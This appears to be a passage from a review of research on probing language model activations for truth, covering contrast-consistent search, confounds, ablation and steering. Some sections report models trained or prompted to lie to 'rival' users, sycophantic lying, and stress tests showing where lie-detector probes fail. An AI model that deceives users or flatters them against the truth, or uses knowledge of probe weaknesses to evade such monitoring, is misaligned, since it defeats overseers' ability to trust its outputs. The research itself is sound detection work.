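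That would be easy to test, because $K_q$ is already a count of pairs. One could show the model each pair as options A and B, in both orders, and use the average logit margin to choose. If the probe still ranked more pairs correctly than the model did, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger. Gekhman and colleagues' questions may also explain some of the difference, since the models answered only about a fifth of them correctly.

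TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, was the exception. Armstrong and colleagues' probe beat the model's own output there in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, although the advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B. A probe that used only the answers retained 96% of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the activations encode whether the answer's text is true, and that the outputs of larger models begin to reflect this too.

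The transfer to other statements supports this interpretation, but the benchmark exaggerates the advantage. Lin and colleagues filtered the questions against GPT-3, so the output baseline is low to begin with. A probe could also learn from fifty labelled questions that the familiar answer is usually wrong on this benchmark, or learn the wording cues that Namjoo and colleagues found. The direction for TruthfulQA was also nearly at right angles to the directions for the other three benchmarks, which agreed with each other. If the probes had found one general truth direction, all four should have agreed.

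### What activations add to the output

A probe can be less accurate than the output and still contain information the output lacks, as the invented example with a truth signal showed. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) therefore measured the conditional gain in predicting whether a model's answer was wrong, instead of comparing probe and output directly (*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*). Their baseline combined the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers.

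The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple-choice questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the scores are AUCs. The last column is the gain divided by the headroom, taking an AUC of 1 as the ceiling.

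| Model and task | Output baseline | Activations alone | Both | Gain | Gain / headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 | 0.14 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 | 0.16 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 | 0.24 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full reply in baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.0387 | 0.17 |

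All the gains are statistically significant. They are much larger on multiple choice, mostly because the baseline leaves more room for improvement there. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains are nearly the same on both tasks once the baseline includes Llama's whole reply rather than only the option it chose. Qwen usually replied with only a letter, so adding the full reply hardly changed its result. On the identifier task, a classifier given only the identifier that Qwen had named reached an AUC of 0.983, since it could learn which identifiers were fake.

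Li, Ma and Wang improved the probe by turning each identifier into a statement that it existed and probing the activations for that statement. The AUC of Qwen's activations alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043, so most of what the better probe found was already in the outputs.

On multiple choice, Li, Ma and Wang found that the activations alone did better than the output baseline, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse. The probes had different tasks: Armstrong and colleagues' had to identify the correct answer, which is also the model's task when it chooses a letter, while Li, Ma and Wang's had to predict whether the chosen letter was wrong. Li, Ma and Wang's probe was also trained on well over a thousand labelled questions. A model could easily be better at choosing answers than its probabilities are at identifying its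 mistakes.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, controlled for output confidence when testing a different kind of probe, whose target was per-token loss, or surprisal. Confidence was the probability of the model's top choice. Carmichael converted all the variables to ranks, predicted both the probe's score and the loss from confidence and the length of the activation vector, and correlated what those predictions left unexplained.

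For the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation between the probe and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289. It fell further, to 0.211, after also controlling for how spread out the model's predictions were. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and vector length removed 44% to 76% of the correlation. The average was 60%, so more than half of what these probes detected was typically available from the output.

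What remains may have little practical use. Carmichael reports that when each method flags the 20% of cases it rates as most suspect, the probe catches about one in eight of the errors that confidence misses. On GPT-2, the figure was 14.9%, but flagging tokens at random would have caught 13.0%. The probe's target is loss rather than truth, and a true but unexpected word has a high loss. On TruthfulQA, the probes were close to chance at detecting confident falsehoods, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57.

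### Why Llama appears on both sides

Some studies that report a large gain from activations use a baseline with no information about the model's output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on the last token of a question to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its answer would be correct. The baselines were classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. They are a good test of whether a probe merely recognises hard questions. The table shows how many percentage points the probe gained over the strongest baseline on two sets of trivia questions.

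| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

On a third set, which Kazei wrote to include obscure facts, the gain for Qwen3-1.7B was at most 3 points and within the noise. Model size doesn't explain the contrast with Llama, because Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's refusals don't explain it either. Llama declined to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, but its gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when Kazei dropped the refusals. Kazei's best guess is that the contrast comes from a stage in Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it tends to get wrong.

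Llama therefore has by far the largest gain in Kazei's study, but the Llama model in Gekhman and colleagues' main experiment had the smallest gap of the three. These results are compatible because the baselines differ. If training taught Llama to detect its likely errors and act on them, its activations should predict correctness much better than the question does. But its own judgments should also be good, leaving little for a probe to add. P(True) did unusually well for Llama in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, as expected under this explanation.

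Carmichael's results support the same conclusion. With confidence controlled for, the correlation for Llama 3.2 3B was only 0.09, the lowest of the 14 models in the cross-family comparison. Li, Ma and Wang's results fit this conclusion less well, since activations added at least as much for Llama as for Qwen on multiple choice. None of these comparisons is exact, because the studies used different versions of Llama and different targets. Measuring how much of Llama's 24.9 points on PopQA can't be recovered from its outputs would require adding answer probability and P(True) to Kazei's baselines and running the same questions again.

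## Which other properties can pass for truth in a probe?

A probe can outperform baselines based on surprisal, wording and the model's own answers and still detect something other than truth. In most truth datasets, a true statement is also what most people believe, what the speaker in the text believes, what the user expects to hear and what the model is supposed to say. These properties differ only in unusual cases, so the labels fit all of them equally well and don't determine which one the probe learns to detect.

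| Property | A case in which it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| What most people believe | A common misconception, as in TruthfulQA |
| What a speaker in the text believes | A flat-earther describes the Earth |
| What the user expects | The user has asked for dishonest statements, and the model makes a true one |
| What the task prescribes | The instructions tell the model to lie to a rival |

### Searching for truth without labels

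People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, so a method that needs no labels might reveal things a model knows and people don't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a model share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

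CCS starts from yes-or-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", that minimises the average of this loss:

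$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after Burns and colleagues moved the cutoff to balance them, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate (82.1% before and 83.8% after). Correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just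 by being unusual input. The result therefore may not show that the model kept its knowledge while imitating mistakes.

### Why 50% is the wrong baseline

The CCS loss is the same for a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong, since both are perfectly consistent. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe under both labellings and kept the higher accuracy. A probe that is right on 30% of the questions counts as 70% accurate, and no probe can score below 50%. Coin flips scored this way would average about 52% on 400 questions.

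In a replication, untrained linear probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, well above chance, though CCS was still clearly more accurate. A random direction can do this well only if true and false answers lie far apart in the activations, so that many directions partly separate them. The result supports the idea that truth, or something correlated with it, is prominent in these activations. But it also means that the baseline for CCS should be the accuracy of untrained probes on the same data, scored the same way.

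The replication also found more than 20 directions, all at right angles to one another, that were about as accurate as the one CCS finds. These directions don't necessarily represent different properties, because when two groups of points are far apart, many different boundaries will divide them in the same way.

Burns and colleagues' results suggest that consistency contributes little. They also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). This method does not use consistency, yet it averaged 70.1%, only about a point below CCS.

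### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Take any feature $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has more than ten words. Now let the probe output $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The loss is

$$L = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

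which is the lowest possible value. A probe for the length of the question satisfies the loss as well as a probe for the answer does. The proof shows only that such probes exist. It doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such feature, or that training would find it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS training finds. CCS normally learns to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to chance for CCS, the principal component and a standard clustering method. They trained CCS 50 times from different random starting weights, and many of the resulting probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

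In a more realistic version, they inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, but it took several in an instruction-tuned version of T5.

In the subtlest version, Alice gives no opinion on the text in question. The prompt shows her naming the topics of other texts correctly, except that she refuses to say "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, but they were still accurate on other topics. The other two methods still mostly gave the right answer.

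Farquhar and colleagues point out that, on the movie reviews, the CCS probe could be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. This explanation is simpler than saying CCS had found the beliefs of a simulated character, but it is harder to apply to the company texts, which contain no stated opinion to match. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers. CCS missed them because nothing in the method made it select the correct answer over a more prominent feature.

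Later work found the same problem with less artificial distractions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used comments from a fact-checking website, labeled for both factual correctness and political stance. Even with a prompt about correctness, nearly all the methods tested made predictions that matched political stance better than correctness. These included a probe trained with labels on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" comparisons. Such probes had transferred very well to Spanish translations, but those statements contained no competing feature as prominent as politics.

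*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a repair that groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on some of their tasks, it didn't change their overall conclusions. Such methods can also miss properties that are not prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method that searches for labels that are consistent and predict one another. The method did no better than guessing on a task where the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun.

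### When truth and the prescribed answer share a label

The labels used to train a probe for truth may fit another property just as well. Jayabahu (2026) studied this with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the other one.

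In every ally trial, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe fitted to the true bit on ally trials is therefore the same probe, with the same weights, as one fitted to the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In rival trials, the two labels are always opposites. Here are four rival trials with invented probe scores:

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
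|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Of the four pairs that combine a trial whose bit is 1 with one whose bit is 0, the probe ranks only B against C correctly, so its AUC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the pairs are the same but the correct order is reversed. The probe now ranks the other three pairs correctly, and the AUC is 0.75. The two values always add up to exactly 1:

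$$\text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A truth AUC far below 0.5 is also a high AUC for the prescribed answer, so it could mean that the probe reads that answer or that the model has learned to hide the truth. We can't tell which from the ally trials.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals in every test trial. At the last layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged a truth AUC of 0.006 over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed at random between trials, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which letter the model was about to output.

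The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including rival trials with truth labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two properties. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But the model in that test had been instructed to deceive, and it deceived only part of the time. Reward training never produced a model that deceived reliably on this version.

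Even with perfect aliasing, a probe fitted on ally trials doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on that prompt's ally trials with one fitted on another prompt's. Both had perfect accuracy on new ally trials, but their truth AUCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Good results on new examples of the same kind therefore don't show which of two properties a probe will follow when they disagree. Jayabahu also mentions AUCs of about 0.37 that two other groups reported for deception probes, but doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused them.

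### One truth signal or several?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, examined how well probes transfer between different kinds of truth and lying. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of statement:

| Type | True example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
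| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling the jury the correct information is not wrong |

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after an expert user had named a preferred answer. They counted an answer as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a case in which the same user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish them.

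Ying and colleagues built examples of expectation-inverted lying by placing true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods after making this request, so the researchers label the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the other four, but their AUC on the two lying datasets was only about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

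Jayabahu's sum also applies to the expectation-inverted results, because those labels are the reverse of literal truth. An AUC of 0.55 for the inverted labels is an AUC of 0.45 for literal truth, so in this setting the ordinary truth probes followed neither what was true nor what the user expected. The 0.28 becomes 0.72 when the scores are reversed, so the probe trained on inverted labels had learned something related to literal truth, but with the opposite sign.

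Ying and colleagues conclude that the activations contain both general truth directions and more specific ones. On this reading, a probe trained on one dataset mixes the two kinds and fails where the specific part gives wrong answers, much as probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negations. Training on all the datasets forces the probe to rely on the general part. As evidence, they extracted several directions that worked on every dataset, the best of which had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading. After removing these shared directions, they still found others that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the others.

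But the broad probe could also be a sum of separate signals. Suppose one signal is +1 for true factual statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for sycophantic answers, and another is +1 for honest answers to a user, −1 for sycophantic ones and 0 for factual statements. A linear probe that adds these signals would classify both datasets perfectly, even though the model has no single signal for truth. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. They found that pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while pushing them along most of the specific directions strengthened it.

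Both readings predict high accuracy on the training domains, so that accuracy can't distinguish between them. A better test is to train a probe on many kinds of lie and test it on a kind left out of training. The probe should still work if it learned a shared signal, but not if it learned a sum of separate signals. The failure on sycophantic lies looks like the second result, but each of those probes was trained on only one type of statement. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

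The inverted labels are also a problem for the general reading. To do well on every dataset, the broad probe has to rate a true statement as honest in an ordinary context and as a lie after the request for dishonesty, so it can't be detecting literal truth. It may instead detect something closer to whether the statement is what the context calls for, which Jayabahu separated from truth.

The angle between two probe directions is an unreliable guide to whether they share a signal. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of Ying and colleagues' datasets, including definitional and empirical truth, even though transfer between those two had an AUC of 0.99. A cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

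A truth probe might instead track what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe detecting which falsehoods people of a past era believed is nearly at right angles to a truth probe, and treats the two properties as distinct. They may well be, but the angle is weak evidence for this if it was computed with the ordinary cosine. Testing each probe on the other's data would be more convincing.

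### Items on which the properties disagree

These studies all point to the same rule for designing a dataset, which is to include items on which truth and its rivals disagree. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three test sets in this way:

| Rival property | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable |
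| A persona's belief | The model plays Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and only the wrong answer uses them |

They tested eight published probes, which differed mainly in their training data, and each failed at least one of the three tests. They then trained a new probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with the instructions, and it passed all three.

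Von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the published probes failed to flag the characters' false claims, especially when true and false responses followed the same character prompt. But the dataset includes only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly, so truth and the assistant's usual answer coincide throughout. A probe that succeeds on it could be tracking either one. Telling them apart would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

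Reversing the relationship between a rival property and truth works well in a test set but not in training. A probe trained on such data can learn the rival property with the opposite sign, as happens with probes trained only on negated statements. The training data should include both statements where the rival property agrees with truth and statements where it disagrees.

There also have to be enough disagreements. If truth and a rival agree on a share $p$ of the items, and one needs at least $n$ disagreements, Jayabahu calculates that the dataset must have at least

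$$N = \frac{n}{1 - p}$$

items. For 25 disagreements, that is 100 items if the two agree 75% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. If they always agree, no number of items is enough.

Of the rival properties, the labelers' own beliefs fit this last case best. Researchers can use misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion, but labelers cannot identify which of their own current beliefs are false. Researchers could approximate such a test by training a probe on labels from people with ordinary knowledge and testing it on questions where specialists know those people are wrong. For questions that no specialist can answer, they would have to wait until someone settles them.

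## When does decodable information count as a representation the model uses?

Even a probe that passes every test on its inputs and labels shows only that the activations carry information about truth, which the model may not use. Harding addresses this gap with three criteria for representation, each with a test.

Harding splits a model at the layer under study. The earlier layers turn the input into activations $h$, and the later layers turn $h$ into an output. The activations represent a property, such as truth, for a particular task if they meet these conditions:

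| Condition | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs |
| Use | The later layers use this information for the task | Reducing the information, and changing nothing else, makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Correcting them for an input, and changing nothing else, makes the output better |

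"Changing nothing else" is the difficult part. An edit that removes truth may also remove surprisal, and the output may get worse for that reason. Harding therefore requires an edit $a$ that tests use to satisfy

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(g_Y(h) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

Here $g_Z$ is a probe for the property being tested, $g_Y$ is a probe for any other property, $H$ measures the uncertainty of a probe's prediction, and KL measures how much a prediction changes. If $Z$ is truth and $Y$ is surprisal, the edit has to make truth probes less certain while leaving the predictions of surprisal probes almost unchanged. This should hold for every successful probe that might read the activations in a similar way to the later layers. Nobody can check every probe and every property, so Harding suggests training several probes for each property on a finite list, and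 accepts that the evidence for a representation will be a matter of degree.

### Information the experimenter can read and the system can't

Neuroscientists have had the same dispute about brain scans. When a linear classifier can predict what a person is looking at from activity in a brain region, they often conclude that the region represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false.

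The usual defence of the dictum is that neurons probably combine their inputs in a roughly linear way, so a linear classifier can stand in for the next stage of the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they find any combination of signals that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

Decoding accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a brain area represents. Most cells in the brain area MT+ encode the direction of visual motion, compared with fewer than half the cells in V1, an earlier visual area. Yet one study of brain scans reported a classification accuracy of 86% in V1 and only 65% in MT+. A failure to decode can also mislead. In macaques, classifiers could not decode a face's identity from scans of regions that, according to single-neuron recordings, strongly represent it.

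Decoding can succeed even when the system doesn't use the researcher's categories. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because binary and decimal map systematically onto each other, although they represent numbers differently.

One problem with decoding information from brain scans doesn't apply to language models. A scanner averages over patches of tissue more than 2 millimetres wide, so a classifier may be detecting how the scanner happened to sample the cells. A researcher who probes a language model reads exactly the numbers that the next layer receives. But a linear classifier can still pick up information that the model doesn't use. The next layer multiplies those numbers by fixed weights, and if the weights map the direction that a probe found to zero, that direction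 has no effect on what the layer computes.

Ritchie and colleagues want researchers to connect the structure of brain activity to behaviour. In two studies, the further an object's activity pattern lay from the classifier's boundary, the faster people categorised the object. Researchers could similarly check whether a statement's distance from a truth probe's boundary predicts the model's own logit margin between TRUE and FALSE, among statements with equal surprisal. A correlation would be better evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy is, but it could still come from a signal that merely accompanies the one the model uses, and ruling that out requires changing the activations.

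### Information that a task doesn't need

Networks encode a good deal of information that they don't need for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one version only on past-tense pairs, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on this version still detected the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on the same kind of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

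Much of this information was already in the initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

They also built an artificial task in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could tell from the activations, with accuracy well above chance, whether a string contained it. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

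A language model that has to predict every kind of text is more likely to need information about truth than these networks were to need the letter *c*, but probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs it.

### Erasing a property from the activations

Researchers mainly edit activations in two ways. Ablation deletes the part of an activation vector that lies along some direction, and steering adds a vector to it:

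$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\theta$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is a probe direction of length 1, $\theta$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. After ablation, every statement has a value of zero along $\hat{w}$, so later layers can't use that direction to tell statements apart. Ablation tests whether the model needs the information, and steering tests whether changing it is enough to change the output.

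In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used repeated ablation to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until no probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than about a percentage point. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in percent. Without deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

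| Property | Guessing | Probe | Directions deleted | Word prediction, random deletion | Word prediction, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
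| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Deleting the part-of-speech directions from BERT's activations damaged its predictions much more than deleting random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. The result for grammatical relations is almost no evidence of use, because it came from deleting 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and deleting almost any 738 ruins BERT's predictions.

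Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions when it could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for deleting random directions. BERT therefore seems to make a little use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out a word from its context. Whether a model uses a property can depend on the task, as Harding's definition allows.

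Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had deleted more than they intended, by giving BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully with the 12 part-of-speech tags and almost fully with the 45. It reached only 73.8% with grammatical relations, so deleting those must have removed other information too.

One could adapt this check to truth by deleting truth information from the activations, then giving the later layers each statement's surprisal instead of its truth label. If the model's truth judgments recovered, much of the deleted information would have been surprisal.

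### Why removing one direction doesn't test necessity

Many studies ablate only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows how this can mislead with a two-number example. Suppose the activations store a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. If the later layers read the second number, the output won't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need $y$. If they read the first number, the output will get much worse even though the activations still contain $y$.

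The same thing happened in small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an even or odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, a new probe matched the original probe's accuracy in nearly every case. On two of the tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found by repeated probing reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Random deletions of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

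One training run was an exception. Deleting 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but the network performed as well as before. Either the network did not need the information at that layer, or it had stored the information in a form that linear probes can't read.

Models may also store redundant copies of information about truth, since the replication of Burns and colleagues' work found many equally accurate directions. Ablating only one of these directions would provide little evidence about whether a model relies on that information.

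But deleting more directions makes surprisal harder to control for. Each further direction may carry other properties that correlate with truth, and Harding points out that repeated ablation has no safeguard against changing them. Complete erasure is also difficult in larger models. With up to 256 deletions, *Refit the Probe* reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases for pretrained models with 768 or more dimensions.

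### Steering a model's truth judgments

Marks and Tegmark used steering to test whether LLaMA-2 models use the truth directions their probes had found. They first looked for activations that affect a truth judgment. They gave a model two labelled statements and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which it had to label TRUE or FALSE. They replaced the model's activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto, and recorded how much the answer changed.

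Activations mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the point where the model gives its answer. Marks and Tegmark steered the activations at the end of the statement, since these could summarise the whole sentence. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

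They tested the vectors on Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. The effect of steering false statements towards truth is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises $D$ for the false statements to 0.4. Steering has then shifted $D$ by 1.2 out of a gap of 1.6, so the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means steering did not change $D$, and an effect of 1 means the model called the false statements TRUE as confidently as it did the true ones.

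These are the effects of vectors that point from one class's average activation to the other's. The last row comes from the control texts that end in either a likely or an unlikely token.

| Source of the vector | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
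| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can change the models' judgments about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the models use something the two topics share. Probe accuracy predicted these effects poorly. Logistic regression probes classified the translations about as well, but their direction for cities had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13B model.

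The last row is a problem for the claim that the shared feature is truth. Marks and Tegmark call it a "surprisingly good baseline", though still weaker than the truth directions. In the 70B model, however, it was better than three of the four truth directions at making false statements pass as true. The difference is clearest for making true statements pass as false, where its effect was 0.27 and the truth directions had effects of 0.89 or more.

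Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likelihood vector may have done so well because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on these translations. They could not explain why it worked even though the probe it came from was inaccurate on many other datasets. The vector's length may have helped, since they scaled each vector using its own training data. Their main comparison doesn't include random vectors of the same length, which would show how much adding any vector that long changes the answers.

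*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's definition ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The objection matters for Marks and Tegmark's result because their prompts asked for TRUE or FALSE. A model might compute truth when it has to label statements but not use it when continuing ordinary text.

### A control for how expected the text seems

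A steering vector could raise the probability of TRUE in at least three ways. It could change whether the model represents the statement as true, change how expected the text seems, or make the model more likely to agree. The table shows what adding such a vector should do in three tests, if the model normally answers all of them correctly.

| What the vector changes | "Paris is in Germany": TRUE or FALSE? | "Paris is not in France": TRUE or FALSE? | "Paris is in Germany": is this wrong, YES or NO? |
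|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | towards TRUE | towards TRUE | towards NO |
| How expected the text seems | towards TRUE | towards FALSE | towards NO |
| Tendency to agree | towards TRUE | towards TRUE | towards YES |

The middle test distinguishes truth from expectedness because a false denial such as "Paris is not in France" is highly expected text. A model that judged truth from expectedness could answer correctly only by reversing its usual rule whenever the text contained "not". Making a denial seem more expected should then push the model further towards FALSE. Marks and Tegmark measured their effects on affirmative translation statements, as in the first test, where all three explanations make the same prediction.

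One can also remove expectedness from the steering vector itself. If $\hat{s}$ is the direction of a linear surprisal probe, with length 1, the corrected vector is

$$\theta_{\perp} = \theta - (\theta \cdot \hat{s})\,\hat{s}$$

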